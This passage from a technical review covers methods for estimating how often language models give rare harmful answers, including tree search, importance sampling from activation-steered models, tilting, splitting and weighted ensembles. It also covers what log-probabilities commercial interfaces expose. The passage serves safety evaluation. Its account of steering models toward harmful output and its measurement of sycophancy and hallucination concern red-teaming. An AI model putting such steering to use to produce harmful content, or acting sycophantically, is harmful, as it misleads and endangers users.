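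The comparison of compute budgets is also biased towards tree search. It counts one token for each partial answer the method expands, but scoring the 10 or 20 new partial answers from each expansion also requires running the model. Each experiment took about an hour on one H100 chip, long enough for direct sampling to produce far more than a few dozen answers.

Most of the experiments judged answers by looking for listed words. One answer counted as harmful even though it gave nitroglycerin, under its chemical name, as an ingredient of nitroglycerin. With a word list, the assumption that a harmful partial answer stays harmful however it continues is true by definition, because the listed word remains in the answer. The assumption may fail for a judge that considers meaning, since a partial answer that looks like instructions may turn out to be a warning.

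Tree search is most useful for finding examples and explaining how they arise. Phi-4 gave a low probability to an odd opening token, "IAA", but harmful answers followed when it appeared. (The paper's discussion attributes this finding to the second experiment, but the answers with that token are listed under the first, which tested Phi-4.) An evaluator who knows of such an opening can read its probability and sample only the continuations. If the opening had a probability of one in a million and half its continuations were harmful, it would contribute 0.0000005 to p, and a few hundred samples would be enough to measure that contribution.

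### Why an upper bound is harder

A release decision usually needs an upper bound on p, and tree search rarely provides a useful one. A harmful branch can be counted as soon as the judge recognises it, but a harmless partial answer may still turn harmful later. Only finished answers can be ruled out:

p ≤ 1 − total probability of the finished outputs known to be harmless.

To show that p is below 0.0001, the evaluator would have to find harmless answers that together make up more than 99.99% of the probability. If a typical answer has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, its probability is about 2 × 10^−22, so the evaluator would need more than 10^21 answers. Boyd and colleagues tried a search that keeps enough partial outputs to cover a chosen share of the probability, but they left it out of their results because the number of partial outputs grew exponentially with length.

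Log-probabilities can replace sampling for an upper bound when a model has a stock refusal. If one exact sentence makes up 99.9% of the answers to a query, a single pass shows that p is at most 0.001. Getting the same bound by sampling would take about 3,000 clean samples. In most other cases, the evaluator has to combine a guaranteed lower bound from tree search with a 95% upper bound from sampling. For Llama 3.2 3B and the request about explosives, the upper bound is more than 100,000 times the lower bound.

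### What providers return

Outside evaluators can't use most of these methods on the newest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to remove log-probability requests and the settings for temperature and top-P, which discards unlikely tokens. Users report in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 still returned log-probabilities for sampled tokens in their tests, but that requests for those of alternative tokens sometimes failed.

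Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude. The interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field empty in its responses. From Claude 4.7 onwards, it also fixes the temperature at 1 and top-P at 0.99.

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini with the guide *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, but Gemini 3 models no longer return them. A reply to a developer's question on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, confirmed that this was intended. The developer could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Google limited the 2.5 models to existing users in September 2026. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model also ignores custom temperatures and rejects requests in which the evaluator has written the start of the answer.

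For such models, outsiders can only use direct sampling. One advantage of fixed settings is that people testing through the interface can't use the wrong temperature by mistake.

Developers can read the token probabilities of their own models, and anyone can do so for a model whose weights are public. TGI is a program for running such models. According to the forum thread *Add scores output from TGI*, it returns log-probabilities for sampled tokens on request, but scoring a supplied text requires a separate setting when the server starts.

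An interface may list only the most probable tokens at each step, say the top 20. That is enough for partial sampling if the deciding token is on the list. If it isn't, its probability is at most that of the 20th token, but this upper bound may be too high to help with rare outputs.

### Matching the numbers to the deployed model

Even with full access, the probabilities have to describe the model as people will use it. Software may report log-probabilities at temperature 1 while the product runs at another temperature. Converting between temperatures requires the probability of every possible token at each step, because the probabilities must be rescaled to add up to 1. For the twelve-token output, simply dividing the total of −18 by a temperature of 0.7 gives −25.7, which is lower than the true value because it omits this rescaling.

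With truncation, the output's probability in deployment is zero if any of the twelve tokens falls outside the set that the software keeps. If all twelve are in the set, the probability is higher than the untruncated figure.

Hidden reasoning is a larger obstacle. Many current models write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and the probability of the answer depends on it:

P(answer) = E[P(answer | reasoning)].

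Scoring an answer directly after the query skips the reasoning, so it measures a different setup. The evaluator can instead sample the reasoning many times and read the answer's probability after each sample, which is partial sampling again. This requires access to the reasoning text, which Anthropic's compatibility interface, for example, does not return. It may also save few samples, because the reasoning often determines the answer. In a multiple-choice test, the letter's probability will then be close to 0 or 1 each time, and the evaluator will learn hardly more from reading it than from sampling the letter.

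Small rounding errors also accumulate over a long output. If each token's log-probability is off by about 0.01 and the errors are independent, the total is off by about 0.035 for 12 tokens, or 3.5% of the probability, and by about 0.22 for 500 tokens, or roughly 25%. If all 500 errors point the same way, they add up to 5, which changes the probability by a factor of about 150. The batch-size effect that Thinking Machines found is one source of such errors, so a few long outputs are worth scoring several times under different server loads. The bounds from tree search are also certain only for the probabilities the software calculated.

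| Access | Behaviour | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Any | Direct sampling | Estimate of p, or a zero-count bound |
| Most probable tokens at each sampled step | Depends on one token that is usually on the list | Partial sampling | Estimate of p |
| Log-probabilities for supplied text | One exact output | Add the log-probabilities | Exact p |
| Log-probabilities for supplied text | A choice from a short list after a fixed beginning | Read the option's probability | Exact p for that format |
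| All token probabilities at each step | A keyword anywhere in the answer | Sample answers and add the keyword's probability at each step | Estimate of p |
| All token probabilities and internal activations | Recognisable from a partial answer | Tree search | Certain lower bound, often very low |
| Log-probabilities from the model and from an altered version of it | Many wordings, judged by meaning | Reweighted samples from the altered model | Estimate of p |

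## Sampling from an altered model and reweighting

Direct sampling is slow for rare behaviours because almost none of the outputs show them. An evaluator with full access to a model can alter it to make the behaviour common, sample from the altered version, and reweight the outputs to correct for the alteration. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It can reduce the number of outputs needed from a million to a thousand, but it can also produce an estimate that looks precise and is ten times too low.

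### The correction

The *target model* is the model under test, and the *proposal model* is the altered version. Let P(o) be the probability that the target model gives output o to the query, and Q(o) the probability that the proposal model does. The hit probability p is the sum of P(o) over all the hits. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(o) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = sum over hits of P(o) = sum over hits of Q(o) × P(o)/Q(o).

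The last expression is an average over outputs from the proposal model, in which a miss counts as 0 and a hit counts as its *weight*, w(o) = P(o)/Q(o). The evaluator therefore draws k outputs from the proposal model and calculates

estimate of p = (sum of the weights of the hits) / k.

To find a weight, the evaluator adds up the output's token log-probabilities under each model, subtracts the proposal model's total from the target model's, and exponentiates the difference. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal model can produce every hit that the target model can.

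Suppose the target model begins its answer with "Sure" in one of every 5,000 outputs, half of those answers are hits, and all other answers are refusals. Then p is 0.0001. The proposal model begins with "Sure" 20% of the time and otherwise behaves identically, so every hit has a weight of 0.0002/0.2, or 0.001. A thousand outputs from the proposal model will contain about 100 hits, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.0001. The relative standard error is 9.5%. Direct sampling would need about 1.1 million outputs for the same precision.

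### How a few weights can ruin the estimate

The ideal proposal model would produce only hits, in the same proportions as the target model does. Every weight would then equal p, so a single output would give p exactly. Nobody can build this proposal in practice, because it requires knowing all the hits and their total probability. Real proposals make some hits much more common but not others.

Suppose the target model has two kinds of hit:

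| Kind of hit | Probability under target | Probability under proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Second | 0.00009 | 0.00001 | 9 |

The true p is again 0.0001. In 99% of runs of 1,000 outputs, the evaluator sees about 100 hits of the first kind and none of the second. The estimate is then about 0.00001, ten times too low, with an apparent standard error of 9.5%. In the other 1% of runs, a hit of the second kind appears and raises the estimate to about 0.009, 90 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over all runs, even though almost every individual run gives a value far from p.

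The usual warning sign is the *effective sample size*, calculated from the weights of the hits:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

If 99 hits have a weight of 0.001 and one has a weight of 0.1, the large weight accounts for half the estimate, and the 100 hits carry about as much information as four equally weighted ones. A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but the estimate can still be wrong when the effective sample size is high. In the two-kinds example, all 100 hits have the same weight in 99% of runs, which gives an effective sample size of 100.

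The estimated standard error can also fail to reveal this problem, as Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. In one of their examples, it stays fairly small up to a million samples even though the estimate has not converged. They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated runs and accepting the sample size only if this average is small, say below 0.01. But they also construct a case like the one above, where one neglected outcome has a huge weight and the check passes too early.

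Their main result gives the number of samples that importance sampling needs. For a rare behaviour it is roughly

k ≈ e^D, where D is the average of log( P(o) / (p × Q(o)) ) over hits from the target model.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the distribution of the target model's hits is from the distribution of the proposal's outputs. With direct sampling, Q equals P, so D is log(1/p) and e^D is 1/p, the average number of samples needed to get a hit. In the "Sure" example, e^D is 10. The estimate begins to work at about these sample counts, and a 10% standard error takes around a hundred times as many samples in both cases.

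A coin-tossing example shows how much a good proposal can save. The chance of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is about 1.5 × 10^−17. If the evaluator instead tosses a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and reweights, e^D is about 5, and around 510 sets of tosses give a 10% standard error. (Chatterjee and Diaconis print a probability near 10^−45 and a sample size near 10^28 for this example, but the exact binomial sums give the figures here.)

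The required sample size grows exponentially with D, so reweighting is difficult for long outputs. If the proposal's mismatch adds 0.05 to D for each token, a 200-token answer has a D of 10 and needs about 22,000 samples. At 0.1 per token, the same answer needs about 485 million.

The formula can still be too optimistic when the ratios vary widely, because D averages their logarithms, which dampens the influence of rare, very large weights (*Beyond exponential tilting*, 2026). In the two-kinds example, e^D is about 29,000, but 90% of the target model's hits have a ratio of 90,000. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition that k has to be much larger than the ratio for nearly all of the target model's hits. It also proves that a large number of hits under the proposal is necessary but not sufficient. An evaluator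 can't verify the condition from the proposal's outputs alone, because the proposal may rarely produce the hits that matter most.

### A steered proposal model

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to harmful answers. They make their proposal model by steering, which means shifting the target model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. A stronger shift produces more hits but takes the proposal further from the target, which makes the weights more uneven. Two other settings bring the proposal back towards the target.

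The first is mixing. At each step, the proposal's probability for the next token is

(1 − a) × steered probability + a × target probability,

where a is a share between 0 and 1. With a above 0, the proposal can produce any text that the target can. The second is switching. The mixed model writes the first tokens of the answer, and the target model writes the rest. After the switch, both models give every token the same probability, so the later tokens cancel out of the weight. This limits the damage from long answers, and it suits behaviours whose outcome depends largely on the opening words.

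To choose the settings, the researchers use the cross-entropy method, a standard technique in rare-event simulation:

1. Draw outputs from proposals with many random combinations of settings.
2. Judge the outputs and calculate the weight of each hit.
3. For each candidate combination, calculate the log-probability that it assigns to each hit, multiply by the hit's weight, and add up the results.
4. Choose the combination with the highest total.

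The third step needs no new outputs, since one pass through the model scores an existing output under a new combination. The combination with the highest total has the lowest estimated D, and D determines how many samples are needed. But the method estimates D from weighted hits, so it can miss a kind of hit that none of the random proposals produced. Angell and colleagues ran the search on 10% of their 313 harmful requests and used the winning combination for all 313.

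They then drew 1,000 outputs per request from the proposal, reweighted them, and compared the resulting estimates with those from 10,000 direct samples from each of the five target models. The two estimates were close for most requests. In a separate comparison with 500 samples, the chosen settings had a lower error than the alternative steering strengths for every model. The researchers estimate that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and say that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

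The saving in compute is smaller than the saving in samples because, until the switch, each token requires a pass through both the steered and the target model, and the search for settings also takes compute. The search matters less when one proposal serves hundreds of queries, since its compute is spread across them.

Angell and colleagues also tested ordinary questions that might draw out two unwanted traits, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (making up facts). A typical hallucination question was about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, which doesn't exist. They put 20 questions for each trait to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted as a hit if both scores were at least 50. Requiring coherence matters because heavy steering can produce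 nonsense.

Reweighting was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. As the theory would suggest, its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination in these tests. Beh and colleagues conjecture, based on a standard test problem, that once direct sampling produces plenty of hits, it may converge faster than sampling from a proposal designed for the rare event.

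### Testing the accuracy claims

The method's agreement with direct sampling is evidence that its estimates are accurate. But the comparison leaves out requests for which direct sampling produced no hits, and those are the requests for which an evaluator most needs the method.

At p = 0.0001, the reference values from direct sampling have a standard error of 100%, so the true saving could be larger or smaller than 10 to 20 times.

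Angell and colleagues' direct sampling of the worst rewordings, mentioned earlier, supports the high estimates. They drew 200 new outputs per query, and the observed hit rates agreed with the estimates. This check also excluded queries with estimates of zero.

The lowest estimates have no comparable support. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the paper estimates Phi-4's hit probability at 5 × 10^−12. Ten thousand samples without a hit could only show that p is below 0.0003, which is 60 million times the estimate. Drawing enough direct samples for a 95% chance of at least one hit at the estimated rate would cost about $50 million at the earlier price of $84 per million answers.

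An estimate as small as 5 × 10^−12 is a reason for caution. It came from at most 1,000 samples, so the weights of all the hits added up to no more than 5 × 10^−9, and each hit was at least 200 million times likelier under the proposal than under the target. The target model may have other, more typical ways of answering harmfully that the proposal rarely produces, as in the two-kinds example. A careful report would treat 5 × 10^−12 as the probability of the kinds of hit that the proposal found, and would also give an upper bound from direct sampling.

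An outside test gave less favourable results. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) compared the method with their own, which the next section covers. In the first experiment, a 33-million-parameter story-writing model continued a children's story, and a hit was a toxic continuation. Each run used 14,336 samples. About 45% of the proposal's outputs were hits, but the effective sample size averaged 747.

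The estimates varied widely from run to run, even though those figures look excellent. Their standard deviation was 0.000037, three times the reference value of 0.0000124. Direct sampling with the same number of outputs would have been slightly more precise for this query, with a standard deviation of about 0.000029, but it would have returned zero in 84% of runs, compared with 11% for reweighting.

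The second experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and three harmful requests, with 1,024 samples in each of five runs.

| Request | Hit rate in 10,000 direct samples | Hit rate under the proposal | Average reweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 0.57% |

The proposal hardly raised the hit rate for one request and lowered it for the other two, so reweighting could offer almost no improvement over direct sampling. Direct sampling with the same budget, averaged over five runs, would have had standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%. The reweighted estimates had errors of 31%, 44% and 129%. Liu and colleagues had a reason to favor their own method and may have tuned this one less carefully than its inventors did. The results still show that a proposal can fail on a model for which the original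 paper reports success. An evaluator can catch this particular failure by comparing the proposal's hit rate with that of a small direct sample.

A proposal can also become unsuitable when the definition of a hit changes. Liu and colleagues tuned the method for toxicity scores of at least 5 on another story opening, and its average estimate came within 3% of the reference. When they reused the same outputs to estimate how often the score was at least 3, the estimate was 58% too low because the proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories and produced too few milder ones. If an evaluator lowers the judge's threshold, the safe course is to choose new settings and draw new outputs.

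### No hits under a proposal

When none of the proposal's k outputs is a hit, the estimate of p is zero. The samples only limit the proposal's hit probability, q, which is at most about 3/k at 95% confidence. Bounding p also requires a limit on the weights. If no hit can have a weight above W, then p is at most W × q, so the bound on p is about 3W/k. Without a limit on the weights, zero hits from the proposal are not stronger evidence of safety than zero hits from direct sampling, even though the proposal was supposed to make hits common.

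Without such a limit, a run with no hits gives no upper bound on p, because the target model might produce a hit that the proposal has made extremely unlikely.

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, describes a way to limit the weights by including the target distribution in the proposal. For each output, the evaluator chooses the target model with probability a and the steered model otherwise, and the chosen model writes the whole answer. The probability of any output under this mixture is at least a × P(o), so no weight can exceed 1/a. The zero-count bound is then

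p ≤ about 3/(ak).

With a = 0.5 and 1,000 samples, the bound is 0.006. This is twice the bound from 1,000 direct samples and the same as the bound from 500, because only about half the outputs came from the target model. The outputs from the steered model don't tighten the bound, because the bound has to hold even if that model never produces the relevant kind of hit.

Angell and colleagues mix token by token instead, which limits each token's contribution to the weight to 1/a. These contributions multiply, so the weight of a 100-token answer could reach (1/a)^100, or about 10^30 for a = 0.5. Switching to the target model after ten tokens lowers the maximum to 1,024, but 10,000 clean samples would still show only that p is below 0.31. The 0.0 entry for Qwen2.5-7B noted earlier therefore can't support a useful upper bound without further direct samples.

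Guaranteed bounds remain weak even when the proposal finds many hits. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound for weighted samples from a whole-output mixture, and apply it to simulated cars and drones. At 95% confidence it is

p ≤ estimate + √(2V × ln(40)/k) + 7 × ln(40) / (3a(k − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results, with misses counted as zero. (The paper's theorem prints the last term under the square root, but the proof gives this version.) With no hits, only the last term remains, and the bound is about 8.6/(ak). The simpler bound of 3/(ak) is then better.

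Suppose the evaluator draws 10,000 outputs from a half-and-half mixture of the two models in the "Sure" example. About 500 are hits, and the estimate of 0.0001 has a standard error of 4.4%. But the guaranteed upper bound is 0.0018, because the last term allows for undiscovered hits with a weight of 2. Ten thousand direct samples with one hit would give a tighter upper bound of 0.00047. At a million samples, both methods give a bound of about 0.00012.

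So an evaluator who needs both an estimate and a guaranteed upper bound should split the sampling budget, using outputs from the proposal for the estimate and a separate direct sample for the bound.

### Tilting the distribution

Angell and colleagues alter the model and accept whatever distribution results. Dorman and colleagues instead specify the distribution they want and use a slower procedure to sample from it. Their target is TinyStories-8M, the children's-story model from an earlier section, which continues a story about a "rhinoc" for 100 tokens. Each completion o has a score s(o), such as its reading difficulty. The *tilted* distribution is

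P_b(o) = P(o) × e^(b × s(o)) / Z(b),

where b is the strength of the tilt and Z(b) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With b = 1, a completion that scores five points higher than another becomes 148 times likelier relative to it. A negative b favours low scores.

A language model can't generate from this distribution token by token, because the score depends on the finished text. The researchers therefore build a chain of completions, each of which modifies the last:

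1. Cut the current completion at a random point.
2. Let the original model write a new ending.
3. If the new score moves in the favoured direction, keep the new completion.
4. Otherwise, keep it with probability e^(b × change in score), or else keep the old one.

For a tilt of b = 1, a new ending that lowers the score by three points has a 5% chance of being accepted. After enough steps, the chain visits completions in proportion to their tilted probabilities. The procedure only needs the model to continue a partial answer and doesn't use its token probabilities, so it could work through an interface that lets users supply the start of a reply and returns only text.

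The tilt increases in ten steps in each direction. A single large reweighting step can give weights that span many orders of magnitude, so a few samples dominate the result, as *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains for another kind of model. Smaller steps make neighbouring distributions overlap. Dorman and colleagues pool the completions from all the tilts with 200,000 direct ones and use a method from computational chemistry to estimate every Z(b) at once. They can then reweight the pool to recover the original distribution.

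Direct sampling and tilted sampling each used about 400 million tokens per score. That was enough for 4.2 million direct completions or about 8 million steps of the tilted chains, since each step rewrites only half the completion on average. The tilted estimates extended to densities (probability per unit of the score) of roughly 10^−10 for reading difficulty and 10^−14 for the second score, the log-probability of the completion. Direct sampling produced no completions in much of that range. With four other story openings, tilted sampling reached further than direct sampling into nearly every tail, but fell short of it in one.

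The most extreme results are unstable. Dorman and colleagues compared estimates from the first half of each chain with estimates from the whole chain. The change was usually small, but in some of the tail bins it was nearly as large as the final estimate. They conclude that the tail estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. That doesn't follow from their measure, which divides the change by the final estimate. A tenfold rise in an estimate after doubling the chain would give 0.9, and a hundredfold rise would give 0.99. The changes were comparable to the half-widths of the confidence intervals or slightly smaller, which suggests that the chains had not run long enough.

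One cause is that a chain can get stuck. When the tilt strongly favoured difficult text, some chains settled on nonsense such as "Trurururu", repeated at length. The readability formula counts characters per word, so one very long word scores very high. Almost any new ending would lower the score, so the chain rejects nearly every change and yields near-copies of one completion. The researchers discard the first tenth of each chain and drop any tilt for which parallel chains disagree too much, but chains can also agree because they have all missed the same region.

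Tilting also needs a score that changes gradually. If the judge returns only hit or miss, a chain that has not yet found a hit gets no information about which changes would bring it closer to one. Dorman and colleagues recommend tilting by a smoother substitute, such as a count of words that suggest unsafe content, and using the real judge to calculate the probability. The reweighting corrects for the substitute on average. But if the real hits contain few of the chosen words, the tilt makes them rarer than in the original model, and the estimate fails in the same way as in the two-kinds example.

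## Events too rare for direct sampling, and how to score an estimate of zero

Estimating a probability of one in a billion with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 billion direct samples, which would cost about $8.4 million at the earlier price of $84 per million answers. Much of the research on events this rare uses the temperature-0 setting from the first section and estimates the probability that a random input makes a chosen token the model's top prediction.

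### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton built the benchmark that later work on this problem uses. They took three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and wrote eight recipes for random inputs. One recipe produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another produces English words in random order, and a third produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. Every recipe draws its random tokens independently. For each model and recipe, they usually chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, measured on 2^32 random inputs.

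Each method could make about 2^16, or 65,536, model calls per target. With that many calls, direct sampling has only a 6% chance of producing a one-in-a-million target even once.

Two of the methods search for inputs that make the model produce the target. The token-by-token search estimates how much each possible token, at each position, raises the target's logit (the number that the model turns into a probability). It then draws inputs in which the tokens that raise the logit are more common. The random-walk search changes one token of an input at a time and favours changes that raise the target's logit, so it can find combinations, such as two final tokens that have to match. Both searches reweight their results in the same way as the proposal models in the previous section. If a search never finds an input that produces the target, its estimate is zero.

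Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) can estimate the probability of a target token without finding an input that produces it. The model's last step turns a list of 512 activations into a logit for every token. QLD records these activations for 65,536 random inputs and splits each record into the component along one direction that matters for the target and the remainder. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial records. The estimate is the share of these records that would make the model choose the target.

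Suppose the model outputs the target only when both parts are unusually high, and each part is high for one input in 10,000. Among 65,536 records, about 6.6 have a high first part and 6.6 have a high second part. Both parts are therefore high in about 43 of the 4.3 billion possible combinations, or one in 100 million. This estimate is correct if the two parts are independent. The true probability is higher if the same inputs tend to make both parts high, and zero if no input does. QLD makes the parts uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than independence. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of the searches, so the independence assumption probably limited it.

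They scored each estimate p̂ against the true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The table gives the average loss over the eight recipes.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best constant for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
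| Normal curve fitted to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token-by-token search | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk search | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The searches did best, and the random walk led on the two larger models. Even so, a loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate 11 times too high or nearly 4 times too low. The searches also used far more computation in total, because they start again for every target, while QLD reuses one set of samples for all of them.

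The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, is still more interested in methods like QLD, because some inputs are practically impossible to find. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is a scrambled code designed to be irreversible, so nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of that hash's probability.

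### Multilevel splitting

Splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It needs a score that measures how close a sample is to the event, such as the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit. The evaluator sets rising levels of this score, L₁ to L₆, with L₆ as the event itself. Then

p = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂ | L₁) × ... × P(reach L₆ | L₅).

If each of the six factors is 0.1, p is 10^−6. Direct sampling would need 100 million samples for a 10% relative standard error. Estimating each factor from 5,400 independent samples would give the same precision with 32,400 samples in total.

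The difficulty is to get samples that have already passed a level. *Adaptive multilevel splitting* does this as follows:

1. Draw N samples and score them.
2. Set the next level so that a fixed share of them pass, for example the top 10%.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors until there are N samples again.
4. Change each copy many times at random, in a way that preserves the original distribution, and reject any change that takes it below the level.
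5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the event, then multiply the shares that passed.

The fourth step takes the most effort. If the copies barely change, the later levels contain near-duplicates of a few early survivors, and the estimate is much less precise than the formula implies.

Text is hard to change gradually because replacing one token can alter the score completely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore applies splitting to the activations before the model's last step, which can change by small amounts. The method uses 2,000 points, keeps about the top 40% at each level, and makes up to 900 random moves per point per level. A target probability of 10^−9 needs about 23 levels, or some 41 million attempted moves. Each move runs only the model's last step, but an estimate still takes 300 to 400 times as long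 as QLD and three to seven times as long as the searches.

To preserve the original distribution, the method needs a measure of how likely each list of activations is when the input is random. Parulekar and Liu approximate this with a fitted prior. They measure the means and correlations of 65,536 real activation lists and rescale the lists to remove the correlations. They assume that the rescaled numbers are independent and follow a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. The method therefore estimates the event's probability under this fitted distribution, which may differ from its probability under real inputs. Some of the activations it visits may not correspond to any input.

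The assumed tails matter most where there are no data. Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 targets from the hexadecimal recipe with the two-layer model, and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. They found none with the heaviest tails they tried, one with their default, six with lighter tails, and 11 with a normal distribution. The choice of tails made little difference on two other recipes.

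Repeating the estimate doesn't reveal this kind of error, so close agreement between runs is very weak evidence that an estimate is right. The typical spread between runs on the same target was at most about 25%, while the spread of errors between targets ranged from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000.

### Splitting partly written answers

Liu and colleagues use a related method, the weighted ensemble, for sampled answers to a fixed query. The model writes many answers in parallel and pauses at set points. At each pause, the method groups similar partial answers, gives each group about the same number of copies, and weights the copies so that the group's total probability stays the same. The final estimate is the total weight of the hits.

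Suppose 1,000 answers are in progress and ten of them begin with "Sure". The method replaces all 1,000 with 500 copies drawn from those ten and 500 drawn from the other 990. Each "Sure" copy has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002. If 1% of "Sure" answers become hits, the copies yield about five hits with a total weight of 0.0001. A thousand direct samples would contain 0.1 hits on average.

The estimate is right on average for any grouping, but its precision depends on the grouping. The best versions group early text by the model's internal activations and later text by the judge's score. On the toxic-story test from the previous section, one such version returned zero in 3% of runs, compared with an expected 84% for direct sampling. Its standard deviation was about what direct sampling would have with twice as many samples. Grouping by the judge's score alone did worse than direct sampling,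 probably because the first few words of a story rarely look toxic.

The paper reports that its better versions gave average estimates within 1% to 4% of the reference on this test. However, the reference is based on about 13 hits and has a standard error of 28%, so differences this small are uninformative.

The weighted ensemble is more robust than a steered model to changes in the definition of a hit, because the unaltered model generates every token. In the test with a lowered toxicity threshold, the steered model's estimate was far too low, while the versions of the ensemble that used activations gave estimates within about 2% of the reference.

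On the three harmful requests from the previous section, the average estimates for Llama-3.1-8B were off by 14%, 16% and 26%, which shows no clear advantage over direct sampling with the same budget. Hits on those requests are also common enough to measure directly.

### What an estimate of zero should cost

The Itakura–Saito loss divides by the estimate, so it is infinite when the estimate is zero. The squared error of the logarithm has the same problem. Wu and Hilton's searches often returned zero, so the researchers replaced every estimate x with

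a × x^c + b,

and chose a, b and c to minimise the loss against the true probabilities of the other targets. The constant b works as a floor, like those in the earlier section on zero counts, except that the known answers determine its height. Someone testing a new model would not have those answers. The 2024 ranking is therefore a ranking of methods with help that they would lack in use.

Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite without changing the estimates:

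loss = p^(α − 2) × ∫ from p to p̂ of (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The integral adds up the error between the true value and the estimate, with more weight near zero. A larger α increases the penalty for underestimates. The factor in front keeps the loss for a given relative error about the same for every p, and the small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. With ε = 0 and α = 2, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low have the same loss, apart from a slight distortion due to ε.

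An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose ten targets all have p = 10^−7. Method A's estimates are all 30 times too high. Method B is exactly right on nine targets and 1,000 times too low on the tenth. Method C always returns zero. The table gives each method's average loss, using Parulekar and Liu's values of ε in the last two rows.

| Loss | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
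| Squared relative error | 841 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Squared error of log₁₀ | 2.2 | 0.90 | infinite |
| Shifted-power, α = 1.5 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 334 |
| Shifted-power, α = 2 | 2.4 | 99 | 303,000 |

Method B scores best in the first three rows, but at α = 2 its one large underestimate makes it score far worse than A. Squared relative error ranks C above A, although C gives no information. This happens because, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out, an underestimate has a squared relative error of at most 1, while an estimate 100 times too high has one of 9,801. The paper instead reports the error, in orders of magnitude, that 95% of repeated runs stay within.

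The same reversal appears in Parulekar and Liu's average losses for the four-layer model on the 2024 benchmark, which do not include Wu and Hilton's repair.

| Method | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token search | 707 | 538,000 |
| Random-walk search | 380 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 47 | 857 |
| Splitting on activations | 28 | 4,547 |

Splitting on activations has the lowest loss at α = 1.5, but QLD has the lowest at α = 2 because it tends to overestimate and so avoids the largest penalties. The one-layer model shows the same reversal, and on the two-layer model the two methods nearly tie at α = 1.5. The searches, which performed best in 2024, now come last. Most of that change probably comes from counting their estimates of zero, though Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the QLD code that had made it less accurate.

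The new loss still has an arbitrary floor. It gives an estimate of zero about the same penalty as the unshifted loss would give an estimate of ε, so the searches' scores depend heavily on the choice of ε. When the researchers varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the order of the two leading methods barely changed.

The right α depends on how the estimates will be used. Suppose an evaluator thinks p is equally likely to be 10^−6 or 10^−9. At α = 2, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is the ordinary average, about 5 × 10^−7. At α = 1.5, it is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 3 × 10^−8. α = 2 suits an evaluator who will multiply the estimate by the deployment size to predict the number of hits, because that calculation requires the ordinary average. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for comparing methods and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. Evaluators should fix α before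 they see the results, since the choice can change which method scores best.

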